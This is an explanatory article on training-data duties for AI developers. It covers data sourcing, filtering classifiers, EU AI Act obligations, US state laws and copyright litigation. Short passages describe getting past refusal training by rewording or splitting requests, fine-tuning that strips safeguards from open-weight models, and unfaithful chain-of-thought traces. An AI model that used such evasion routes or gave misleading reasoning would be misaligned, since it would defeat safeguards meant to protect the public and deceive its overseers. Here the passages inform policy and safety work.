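# Training data duties for AI developers: lawful sourcing, filtering and the exclusion of dangerous content

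## How models are trained on data, and what developers are asked to control

Artificial intelligence (AI) models learn from training data, which is mostly text but also includes images, audio and video. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, get nearly all their knowledge from it. They learn errors along with facts, and can also learn skills that somebody could misuse and private details about people. Governments have therefore imposed duties on developers regarding the data they train on, and developers have voluntarily taken on others.

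Language models learn by predicting text. Software splits each document into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more likely. A model completes "The capital of France is" correctly because many documents continue that way. The fact ends up spread across many parameters, so there is no single entry that a developer could later find and delete.

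### Where the data comes from

The training corpus is the whole body of material a model is trained on. Most of it usually comes from web crawls, in which a program follows links and saves the pages it finds. Common Crawl, a nonprofit organisation, publishes the best-known collection. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes in full how the Allen Institute for AI built a family of language models, including what went into the corpus. Web pages supplied 76% of the tokens, academic PDFs nearly 14% and program code from GitHub about 7%. Mathematical web pages and papers made up almost all the rest. Wikipedia and Wikibooks supplied 0.04%.

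Other developers draw on a wider range of sources. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, lists sources including old books, court opinions, patents, medical papers and proceedings of the European Parliament. Companies can also buy data or use their customers' data. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists public datasets, pages from Google's own crawlers, commercially licensed material and data from users of its products. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 names Common Crawl and specialised datasets from GitHub and HuggingFace, a site where developers share models and data.

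A growing share of the corpus is synthetic, meaning that another model wrote it. About 10 trillion of the tokens used to train *K2-Horizon* are synthetic, including worked solutions to mathematics problems and programming tasks. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) reports over 8 trillion synthetic tokens, most of them rephrased web text, for a family of models whose largest member trained on 17 trillion tokens. Synthetic text makes the origin of training data harder to trace. The K2 Team can document every prompt it used, but it generated much of the text with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, and OpenAI has not published what that model was trained on.

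Pretraining datasets are too large for developers to read in full. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) puts modern ones at hundreds of millions of documents or more, and the K2 Team scored 7.75 billion web documents. A person checking one of those every second without a break would need about 245 years.

Developers discard most of what they collect. Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion web documents. They used simple rules to remove spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and everything not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. Developers can also decide how often the model sees a document, so the team then weighted what remained. In one illustration, the worst 40% of pages on a topic are removed and the best 5% appear seven times.

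### The stages of training

Pretraining is the first and largest stage, in which the model learns language and general knowledge from a very large corpus. Olmo 3 was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens at this stage, and the largest K2-Horizon model on 15.1 trillion.

The next phase is midtraining, which some papers call annealing. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as a phase between pretraining and the later stages. The model still learns by predicting tokens, but the run is shorter and the data gives extra weight to selected high-quality or specialist material. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, much of it mathematics, code and question-and-answer text, followed by a further 50 to 100 billion to help the model handle long documents. K2-Horizon's midtraining used 1.9 trillion tokens.

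Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Developers use it and related methods, together called post-training, to turn a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests. These methods use different kinds of data from pretraining. Google lists example instructions, data for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and records of which answers people preferred.

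Each stage has its own dataset, so checking one does not cover the others. A developer who removes a subject from the pretraining data can reintroduce it through scientific papers added at midtraining, which is why O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data for both stages.

### Four demands on the data

Laws, technical standards and companies' own commitments use different wording, but most of their requirements for training data concern its quality, legitimacy, diversity or sensitivity.

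Quality means that the data is accurate and complete. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr, 2025) traces one small error, the meaningless term "vegetative electron microscopy", to two papers from the 1950s. Scanning software had read across two columns of print and joined a word from each. Decades later the term turned up in Iranian papers, apparently through mistranslation, since the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by one dot. Given snippets of the original papers to complete, GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Common Crawl was the most likely route into the training data.

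How accurate a corpus needs to be is debatable. The K2 Team left most of its synthetic mathematics unchecked, reasoning that a solution with a wrong answer still contains thousands of tokens of sound steps, and that a few bad tokens are ordinary noise. That seems reasonable for scattered mistakes that plenty of other text contradicts, but less so for a rare technical phrase that almost no other text would correct. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that teaches courses on AI safety, points out that even outright falsehoods may be useful, because a model that has seen misinformation may be better at recognising it.

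Legitimacy means that the developer obtained the data lawfully and on terms that allow its use. The crawler that gathered academic PDFs for Olmo 3 identified itself by name, obeyed robots.txt (a file where a website's owner lists pages crawlers should not visit) and did not bypass paywalls. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes taking raw source code files only under permissive licences, which allow reuse with few conditions.

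Diversity means that the data represents the people, languages and views that the model will deal with. Language is the easiest part to check. Olmo 3's filters kept only English pages, while Google's Gemma 4 covers more than 140 languages, according to NVIDIA. A language count is weak evidence of diversity, though, because a language can be present in tiny amounts. Google (2026), in its public data summary for Gemini, calls the languages in its data "representative of the internet in general", but the internet is a poor sample of the world's speakers. Data can also represent groups of people poorly. BlueDot Impact suggests that if a corpus shows far more men than women in some profession, a developer can add material, including synthetic material, to correct the balance. Engineers also use "diversity" more loosely to mean variety of text. For example, the K2 Team found that 73% of its machine-written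 programming tasks ended with "Good luck!", and deleted the phrase.

Sensitivity covers personal, secret or dangerous content, which the developer should remove or handle with special care. Whether content is sensitive depends heavily on context. A conference paper and a bank statement may both give a person's name and employer, but the paper's author meant to publish them. Ettinger and colleagues therefore asked whether each type of document was intended for the public, and removed 4.9% of their PDFs at this step. Dangerous content is harder to judge, because a published virology paper may help both a vaccine researcher and somebody trying to make a weapon.

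The four demands can conflict. For example, the K2 Team skipped strict checking partly because it would have made the data less varied. Similarly, a developer who deletes every mention of health or ethnic origin to protect privacy can no longer check whether the corpus represents the people concerned.

### Filters, classifiers and thresholds

A filter is any rule or program that decides which documents stay in the corpus. The simplest kind looks for listed words or web addresses. It takes little computation, but it is crude. Snoswell and colleagues observe that deleting every page containing "vegetative electron microscopy" would also remove their own article about the mistake.

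A classifier is a program, usually a small model, that scores how likely a document is to belong to some category. Developers train it on labelled examples. To find poor-quality text, for instance, they might train it with Wikipedia entries as good examples and spam emails as bad ones, then use it to score unlabelled pages. They also have to choose a threshold, the score above which they remove a document.

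A filter's precision is the share of the documents it removes that are unwanted, and its recall is the share of all unwanted documents that it removes. Suppose a corpus has ten documents, four of which are private bank records. A classifier gives the bank records scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.30, where the last is a barely legible scan. It gives the six harmless documents scores of 0.80 (a textbook page with a specimen bank statement), 0.60, 0.45, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05.

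| Threshold | Documents removed | Bank records among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 2 | 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.50 | 5 | 3 | 60% | 75% |
| 0.20 | 8 | 4 | 50% | 100% |

At the strictest setting, the filter catches the blurred scan but also removes four of the six harmless documents. No threshold classifies every document correctly, because the textbook page looks more like a bank record than two of the real ones do. Only a better classifier would help. In a real corpus, the unwanted share is usually far below four in ten, which makes good precision much harder to reach. Recall is also hard to measure, because the documents the filter missed are unlabelled among millions of others.

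In practice, developers combine these methods. O'Brien and colleagues designed a filter to remove text related to biological weapons. It starts with a keyword list, and about 92% of their pretraining documents contained too few of the listed terms to need further review. A classifier can then check the rest and keep the harmless documents, such as those about ordinary biology. Classifiers can also select what to keep based on quality. The K2 Team graded web pages with three classifiers and used the highest grade, so that a page one classifier graded too low could still be kept.

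### Why developers act on the data

Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not fully replace filtering its training data. Most developers train refusals, which stop a good deal of casual misuse, but the model still retains what it learned from the data. Users can sometimes get around a refusal by rewording a request or splitting it into harmless-looking steps.

The weakness is greatest in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and retrain. O'Brien and colleagues report that at most a few hundred steps of fine-tuning consistently undid earlier methods meant to withstand it. They quote Jain and colleagues' 2023 explanation that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" around a model's capabilities and rarely changes the capabilities themselves.

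Another option is unlearning, a group of methods that try to erase chosen knowledge from a trained model, but here too the knowledge tends to survive. According to *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (2026), fine-tuning may change how a model retrieves a fact without removing the fact, and paraphrased or hostile questions can then bring it out. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) describes how a model can also reconstruct the fact from related ones. For example, a model that no longer gives somebody's birthplace may still retain the hospital where she was born and the city where the hospital is. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) examines how further training restores what unlearning had suppressed, and describes a series of studies showing that current techniques are fragile.

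The surest way to remove a document's influence from a model is to retrain the model without it, which is expensive. The main training of the larger Olmo 3 model took about 47 days, most of them on 1,024 specialised processors. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that the processor time for this training and the roughly nine days of post-training that followed cost $2.75 million. A leading commercial model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Filtering the data before training takes much less computing, and O'Brien and colleagues used less than 1% of their total for it.

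Filtering also has gaps. BlueDot Impact warns that a model may piece together dangerous knowledge from harmless-looking science. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use the missing information when it was supplied in a prompt, as a search tool might do.

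## Finding out which rules apply

A developer's duties about training data depend on what it builds, where people can use the result and how binding each rule is. A hiring tool and a chatbot trained on the same data can come under different rules. Most of these rules require a developer to examine its data, record how it prepared the data, or publish a plan for managing risk, and few require anyone to delete anything.

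### A procedure for sorting duties

1. List everything the company makes. European Union (EU) law distinguishes an AI model from an AI system, which is a finished product built on one or more models. A company that makes both has two sets of duties.
2. Estimate how much computing went into training. Some laws apply only above a threshold, which they express in floating-point operations (FLOP), meaning single arithmetic steps. For a language model, the usual estimate is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens.
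3. List the places where people can use the product. The developer's home country is rarely decisive. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company based outside the EU has duties there once it makes a general-purpose model available in the EU, whether as a download, through a cloud service or inside an app.
4. Sort the texts by legal force. A law binds everybody it covers. An official code is voluntary, but regulators accept it as a way of showing that a company obeys a law. A recommended standard is technical guidance that regulators may still rely on in practice. A promise has only the company's reputation behind it, unless some law penalises the company for breaking it.
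5. Check what each text requires the developer to do with the data. A document can mention filtering and require only a description of it.
6. Check the start date, and whether products already on sale are exempt.

### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act is the main law here. Its strictest data rules cover high-risk systems, meaning those for listed sensitive fields such as hiring or credit, and those that serve as safety parts of regulated products. The current wording is in the European Commission's *Article 10*, part of an online guide to the Act. Training, validation and testing data must be relevant and representative enough for the system's intended purpose and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". (Developers use validation data to adjust a model during development and testing data to measure the finished one.)

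The words "to the best extent possible" make the duty one of effort, and how much effort is enough will depend on what the system is for. The Commission's summary on the same page omits those words and describes the requirement as data free of errors, which no developer could achieve with web text. According to a note underneath, however, the summaries are not legally binding.

Article 10 also requires the data to fit the people and setting the system is meant for. If a company trained a hiring tool on CVs from American software firms and sold it to German hospitals, the data would be unsuitable even if every CV were accurate, because developers must take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural and functional setting. They can meet the quality criteria by combining datasets, so a gap in one is acceptable if another fills it.

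The article also lists requirements for managing the data. Developers must know where the data came from and, for personal data, why it was originally collected. They must document their assumptions about what the data measures. In hiring, a common but possibly false assumption is that past recruitment decisions show who was good at the job. Developers must also look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, take measures against them, and identify gaps in the data. If a system involves no model training, these requirements apply only to the testing data. The article does not cover weapons or other dangerous knowledge.

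Article 10 does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and in force since 27 July 2026, postponed it. The rules on high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed fields and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The stated reasons are that technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up their authorities. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Commission had proposed tying the start to a decision that the standards were ready. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, insisted on fixed dates, so the new deadlines hold even if the standards are late again.

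Systems already on the market get a further exemption. If a company lawfully sells one unit before the start date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption gives everyone else a reason to launch early and change little afterwards, though software companies may find it hard to go long without changing a product.

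One related provision already lets developers use, under strict conditions, special category data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, to test for bias.

### General-purpose models in the EU

A general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, can do many different tasks. The European Commission presumes that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. These criteria can wrongly include or exclude some models, because the real test is how general a model's abilities are.

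The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out four main duties for companies that provide such models. They must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Companies that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation and information duties but still need the copyright policy and the summary.

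An open-weight model is not necessarily open-source. To qualify for the open-source exemption, a model must have a licence that lets people use, modify and redistribute it, and the developer must publish its parameters, architecture and usage information. The Commission's guidelines also rule out charging for the model. A company that lets anyone download its model but forbids some uses may therefore fail to qualify.

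Annex XI to the Act lists what the technical documentation must contain. In the extract reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, the list includes where the data came from, how the developer obtained and selected it, and curation methods "(e.g. cleaning, filtering, etc.)". This item only requires developers to describe their methods, so a developer that filtered nothing could satisfy it by accurately recording what it did.

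The Act has stricter rules for models with systemic risk. These are the most capable general-purpose models, whose failures or misuse could affect public health, safety or society on a large scale. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission can also add models below that figure. A company whose model reaches the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, and can argue that the model should not be in the group. The open-source exemption does not apply to these models.

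Article 55 of the EU AI Act, as published by the Future of Life Institute, requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to test their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack. The article does not mention filtering training data, and providers can choose how to reduce the risks.

### The Code of Practice and its line on filtering

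Independent experts drafted a Code of Practice to help companies comply with Articles 53 and 55, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its safety chapter concerns only models with systemic risk. The chapter's chairs wrote that they had assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 companies, and warned that the 10^25 threshold could include hundreds of models within a few years.

Measure 5.1 in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* commits signatories to "appropriate" safety mitigations and gives eight examples. The first is "filtering and cleaning training data", and others include monitoring what users type, training the model to refuse and limiting who has access. The illustration for filtering concerns "unfaithful chain-of-thought traces", not weapons. These traces are written reasoning that does not reflect how a model reached its answer, and a developer that trains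 on them may get a model whose own reasoning is misleading.

Signatories can therefore comply without filtering, but the chapter indirectly gives them some reason to filter, especially if they release open-weight models. Mitigations must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" (the chapter's example is fine-tuning attacks), and signatories must consider how they will distribute the model. O'Brien and colleagues found that refusal training holds up poorly when anybody can retrain the model. A developer that had not filtered would need another defence that survives retraining, or good evidence that the model was not dangerous without one. It would also have to describe its mitigations and their limitations in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

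The chapter's introduction also encourages methods that reduce biological risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", and says that this takes more technical effort.

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a European Commission page, lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which have released prominent open-weight models, are not on the list. They have the same legal duties as the signatories but must show by other means that they comply.

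The Omnibus also mentions data cleaning in connection with a new ban. Since 2 December 2026, companies have been banned from marketing AI systems in the EU that are intended to make sexual deepfakes of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers systems that foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. Recital 12 lists data cleaning as one possible safeguard, along with refusal training, output controls and others. Recitals explain a law but do not create duties, so here too the developer can choose whether to clean its data.

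### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models started on 2 August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them until 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum fine once a company's turnover passes €500 million. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

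The AI Office started quickly, sending its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to the lawyer Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes new complaint channels, including one for businesses that build on a general-purpose model and believe its provider has given them inadequate documentation. That channel could help enforce data duties, because those businesses are more likely than the public to notice what is missing.

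Staffing is a weakness. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people just before the powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). A year earlier, the chairs of the safety chapter had called for 100 people in the Office's safety unit. National authorities, which will supervise many of the high-risk systems, are further behind. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission their single point of contact, as 高 notes, though the deadline was August 2025.

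### The United States

Neither federal law nor the state laws on the most capable ("frontier") AI models require developers to remove dangerous knowledge from their training data. Child sexual abuse images are different because possessing them is a federal crime.

The state laws require a plan. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Developers of such models must write and publish a safety framework if their annual revenue is above $500 million. The framework must explain how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gives expert-level help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The law does not prescribe filtering or any other particular mitigation, but a company can face a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to follow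 its own framework. Data filtering is therefore close to a legal duty only for developers that include it in their frameworks.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. Illinois has passed a similar law, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Auditors may be able to check claims about filtering more easily than the public can, since they could ask to see the filter and its results.

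In early December 2026, Congress had three major AI proposals before it, none of them law: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the news outlet Transformer, all three rely on evaluating models and letting the government block dangerous ones. A regulator with those powers might in practice press a developer to filter its training data.

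### The international promises of 2023

Governments had raised the subject earlier, in two voluntary texts from October 2023. The G7, a group of seven large democracies, adopted a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI under its Hiroshima process. The last of the code's eleven items encourages developers to manage the quality of their training data to reduce harmful bias, and to protect personal data and intellectual property. It does not mention removing dangerous knowledge.

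The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* went further. The government published it just before its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and one of the nine processes it listed was "data input controls and audits". Under this process, developers would check data before training on it and remove material likely to give a model dangerous capabilities. Of all the texts discussed here, this comes closest to a general call for filtering out dangerous content, but it has no legal force.

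Later initiatives mostly left out the UK's process for training data, which now appears mainly as one example in the EU's Code of Practice. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks with risk thresholds, but the text they agreed did not include the UK's process. California and New York later made published frameworks compulsory. In February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development opened a scheme for companies to report publicly on how they apply the G7 code.

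### A worked example

Suppose a Canadian company trains a language model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. It releases the model in 2026 under a free and open-source licence, for download in the EU, California and China. Training takes about 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP (6 × 30 billion parameters × 10 trillion tokens).

In the EU, the model counts as a general-purpose model well below the threshold for systemic risk. The company needs a copyright policy and must publish a summary of its training content. It is exempt from preparing the technical documentation, and the safety chapter of the Code does not apply to it. In California, the model is far too small for SB 53, but a separate state law, AB 2013, requires the company to publish a summary of the training data. In China, binding rules on training data apply if the company offers the public a service based on the model, and a recommended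 standard describes how to sample each data source. No rule in the EU or California requires the company to remove text about weapons.

Now suppose the model has 400 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, which comes to 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The EU presumes systemic risk, so the open-source exemption no longer applies and Article 55 does. The company has to reduce the risk of misuse in a model it cannot recall after release, and filtering becomes one of its better options. The model is still below California's threshold. With this number of parameters, the company would have to train on about 42 trillion tokens to cross it.

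A different firm, based in Dublin, makes the hiring tool by downloading the smaller model and fine-tuning it on a billion tokens of CVs and interview notes. A firm that modifies a model normally counts as the provider of a new general-purpose model only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. The Dublin firm used about 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP, one ten-thousandth of the original compute, so it has no duties under Article 53.

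Its tool is a high-risk system, however, because employment is one of the listed fields. From 2 December 2027, the CVs must meet the standards of Article 10. The firm will also need technical documentation that covers the data's "provenance, scope and main characteristics", as the annex reproduced by the European Commission puts it, and how the firm labelled and cleaned the data. If the firm starts selling the tool in November 2027, neither duty will apply until it significantly changes the design. If it sells the tool to public employers, the 2030 deadline would apply.

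It is less clear whether Article 10 also covers the 10 trillion tokens used to train the original model. The text refers to the data on which developers build the system, without distinguishing pretraining from fine-tuning. The Dublin firm could not check a corpus of that size, even with access to it. Article 25(4) partly addresses this by requiring the supplier of a model and the maker of a high-risk system to agree in writing on what information and help the supplier will provide. Suppliers of most open-source components are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, and the Omnibus added fines for breaches.

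The Canadian company's exemption from documentation is therefore less complete than it looks. From December 2027, the company could need a written agreement with a firm it has never heard of that downloaded its model. It would be prudent to keep good records of the training data despite the exemption. If the company built the hiring tool itself, it would owe both sets of duties and could not claim that it didn't know what was in the training data.

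| Duty | Source | Legal force | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use suitable, representative data with as few errors as possible in high-risk systems | AI Act, Article 10 | EU law | 2 December 2027 for listed fields; 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| Agree in writing to help makers of high-risk systems comply | AI Act, Article 25(4) | EU law | Same dates as Article 10 |
| Document the data and how the developer filtered it | AI Act, Article 53 and Annex XI | EU law, with an open-source exemption | 2 August 2025; fines since 2 August 2026 |
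| Adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of training content | AI Act, Article 53 | EU law | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for older models |
| Assess and mitigate systemic risks | AI Act, Article 55 | EU law | 2 August 2025; fines since 2 August 2026 |
| Apply appropriate mitigations, with data filtering as one example | Code of Practice, Measure 5.1 | Official code, voluntary | July 2025 |
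| Have safeguards against sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material | AI Act, Article 5 | EU law | 2 December 2026 |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | California's SB 53 | State law | January 2026 |
| Publish a safety framework | New York's RAISE Act | State law | 1 January 2027 |
| Sample data sources before and after collection | China's GB/T 45654-2025 | Recommended standard | 1 November 2025 |
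| Manage data quality and protect personal data and intellectual property | G7 Hiroshima code of conduct | Promise | October 2023 |
| Audit data and remove what could create dangerous capabilities | UK's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* | Guidance | October 2023 |

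## Acquiring data lawfully: copyright and opt-outs

Copyright automatically protects almost everything a developer might collect, including books, articles, photographs and program code, even on web pages that anyone can read for free. Training software has to copy works to process them, so the developer needs permission or a legal exception. Whether an exception applies depends on the country and, increasingly, on how the developer obtained its copy.

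| Source | Legal risk | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| Crawling the web | Depends on fair use in the United States and on respecting opt-outs in the EU | The widest, minus the sites that opt out |
| Licences | Low, if the seller really holds the rights | Mostly publishers and archives large enough to be worth a contract |
| Buying and scanning print | Low in the United States on one judge's reasoning, less certain elsewhere | Good for books, but misses anything never printed |
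| Public-domain and openly licensed works | The lowest, if the licence labels are right | Strong in old books, official documents, science and code, weak in everyday writing |
| Synthetic text | Depends on the generating model's terms and training data | Tends to repeat the generating model's habits |

Most developers combine several of these. Crawling also collects personal data, which raises separate legal problems. Some developers also downloaded books from "shadow libraries", websites that distribute pirated copies, which led to the largest copyright payout so far.

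### Fair use in the United States

American law has no specific exception for training. Developers rely on fair use, a defence that permits some copying without permission. Judges weigh four factors:

1. The purpose of the copying. A new purpose, which judges call "transformative", favours the copier, and a commercial one counts against.
2. The nature of the original. Novels get more protection than factual works.
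3. How much of the work the copier took.
4. The harm to the market for the original, including the market for licences.

There is no formula for combining them. Training normally uses entire works, so the arguments are mostly about purpose and market harm.

Two federal judges in California ruled on AI training in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case brought by book authors, Judge William Alsup found that training a language model on books was highly transformative and therefore fair use. He also approved of Anthropic buying printed books, cutting off the bindings, scanning the pages and discarding the paper. Anthropic had also downloaded more than seven million pirated copies to keep in a central library. As EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* explains, Alsup analysed that library separately from the training and ruled against the company on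 it. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, dates the approval of the settlement to July 2026. Because the case settled, no appeals court will review Alsup's reasoning.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer on training, but much more reluctantly. He thought a model could harm authors by flooding the market with competing books (known as market dilution), and that training without permission would often be unlawful for this reason. Meta won because the 13 authors had offered almost no evidence of such harm. Chhabria also declined to treat Meta's downloads from shadow libraries as a wholly separate question, since their eventual purpose was training. The distinction between training and acquisition is therefore clearer in *Bartz* than in American law generally.

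The first appeals court ruling came on 29 September 2026, in a case about a much simpler system. ROSS Intelligence had built a legal search tool using headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters adds to court opinions in its Westlaw database. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the court found 2,243 headnotes original enough for copyright. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the court that the use was not fair because ROSS "aspired to be a direct competitor" and used the material for a very similar purpose.

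Mills reads the decision as ruling out fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. That goes well beyond the holding Montgomery-Reeves states, which concerns a direct competitor with a similar purpose. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court also stressed that this was not a generative AI case, though copyright lawyers expect litigants to test its reasoning in such cases almost immediately. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. The doctrine could plausibly apply to a one-sentence summary of a legal rule.

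The next important decision will come from New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is handling a group of lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft. Both sides have asked him to rule on fair use without a trial. Sag notes in *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation* that this will be the first ruling on the question in the Second Circuit, the federal appeals region that includes New York, and the first anywhere on news publishers' claims. Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside groups on 6 November 2026 (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*).

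### The price of a book

The *Bartz* settlement covered about 482,000 books at roughly $3,100 each. If a used copy cost $15 with delivery, and cutting, scanning and converting it to text cost another $10, Anthropic could have bought and scanned the same books for about $12 million, less than a hundredth of what it paid. These prices are assumptions, and rare or academic books would cost far more.

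That comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of buying, because the settlement left out many of the seven million downloaded files, including duplicates and books without a timely copyright registration. Spread over all seven million, the payment was about $214 a file. Buying that many books at $25 each would have cost $175 million, which is still less than an eighth of the payment.

Licensing the books might have cost more than the settlement. In 2024 HarperCollins arranged for a technology company to license some of its books for AI training at $5,000 a title for three years, split between author and publisher. At that rate, licensing 482,000 books would have cost $2.4 billion. The settlement was therefore cheaper per book than one of the few licences with a known price, which weakens the idea that it led developers to license. It gave them a stronger reason to buy second-hand copies,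 which earn the author nothing.

Anthropic still had reason to settle. American law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work, with the top of the range for wilful infringement. For 482,000 books, total damages would be between $360 million and $72 billion.

Books make up a small part of a modern corpus. At about 130,000 tokens each, roughly 485,000 books would supply some 63 billion tokens, around 1% of what the Allen Institute used to pretrain Olmo 3. Developers can get good long-form writing by buying and scanning books, but this cannot replace a web crawl.

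### The European exception and its opt-out

Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive contains an exception that lets anyone copy works for text and data mining, which the directive defines as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns and trends. The developer must have lawful access to the work, and the rights holder must not have reserved the right to mine it. For material online, the reservation should be machine-readable so that a crawler can detect it. Rights holders cannot opt out of a separate exception for research organisations and cultural heritage institutions.

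Legislators agreed on this text before chatbots were widespread, and rights holders have disputed whether it covers training them. The question reached the EU's Court of Justice in *Like Company v Google*, in which a Hungarian publisher complains that Google's Gemini used its news articles. An advocate general, who advises the Court before it rules, gave his view on 3 November 2026. According to the Court's summary, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he considers that the exception generally permits training.

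This is weaker support for developers than it sounds. The opinion does not bind the Court, although the Court often follows such advice. The advocate general also thinks the Court should decline to answer the questions about training, because there is no evidence that Google trained Gemini on these articles. Szpunar (2026) warns in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* that he sometimes offers only a provisional view on such hypothetical matters. The judges have begun deliberating but have not set a date for judgment.

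His account of the two conditions is still the most detailed guidance available. KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) reports that he thinks lawful access rules out obviously illegal sources, such as shadow libraries, and bypassing technical protection. He accepts robots.txt as a valid way to opt out, and even a sentence in a website's terms of use if current crawlers can reliably understand it. An appeals court in Hamburg took a similar approach in December 2025, when it ruled against a photographer and for LAION, a nonprofit that compiles image datasets. The agency that hosted his picture had prohibited automated use in ordinary English, but the court did not consider this machine-readable by the standards of 2021. Language models can now read such a sentence easily, so the same words might count today, and a developer that checks only robots.txt for opt-outs is taking some risk.

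The advocate general is stricter about chatbots that fetch articles while answering a question, known as grounding. The Court of Justice of the European Union explains that this may infringe publishers' rights if the chatbot gets around a paywall, or if its answer follows the article's wording so closely that the user no longer needs the original. Repeating the facts is allowed. A developer that trains its model lawfully can still infringe through the articles its chatbot retrieves later.

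### The copyright chapter of the Code of Practice

The copyright policy that the AI Act requires must cover opt-outs. According to one of the Act's recitals, the duty applies wherever the training took place. The copyright chapter of the Code of Practice turns the duty into five commitments. Signatories will:

- write the policy, keep it up to date and put somebody in charge of it;
- crawl only lawfully accessible content, which means leaving paywalls intact and avoiding sites that European courts or authorities have identified as persistent, commercial-scale infringers;
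- use crawlers that follow robots.txt, and respect other widely adopted machine-readable opt-outs;
- take technical measures against output that infringes copyright, and forbid infringing uses in their terms;
- name a contact for rights holders and deal with their complaints.

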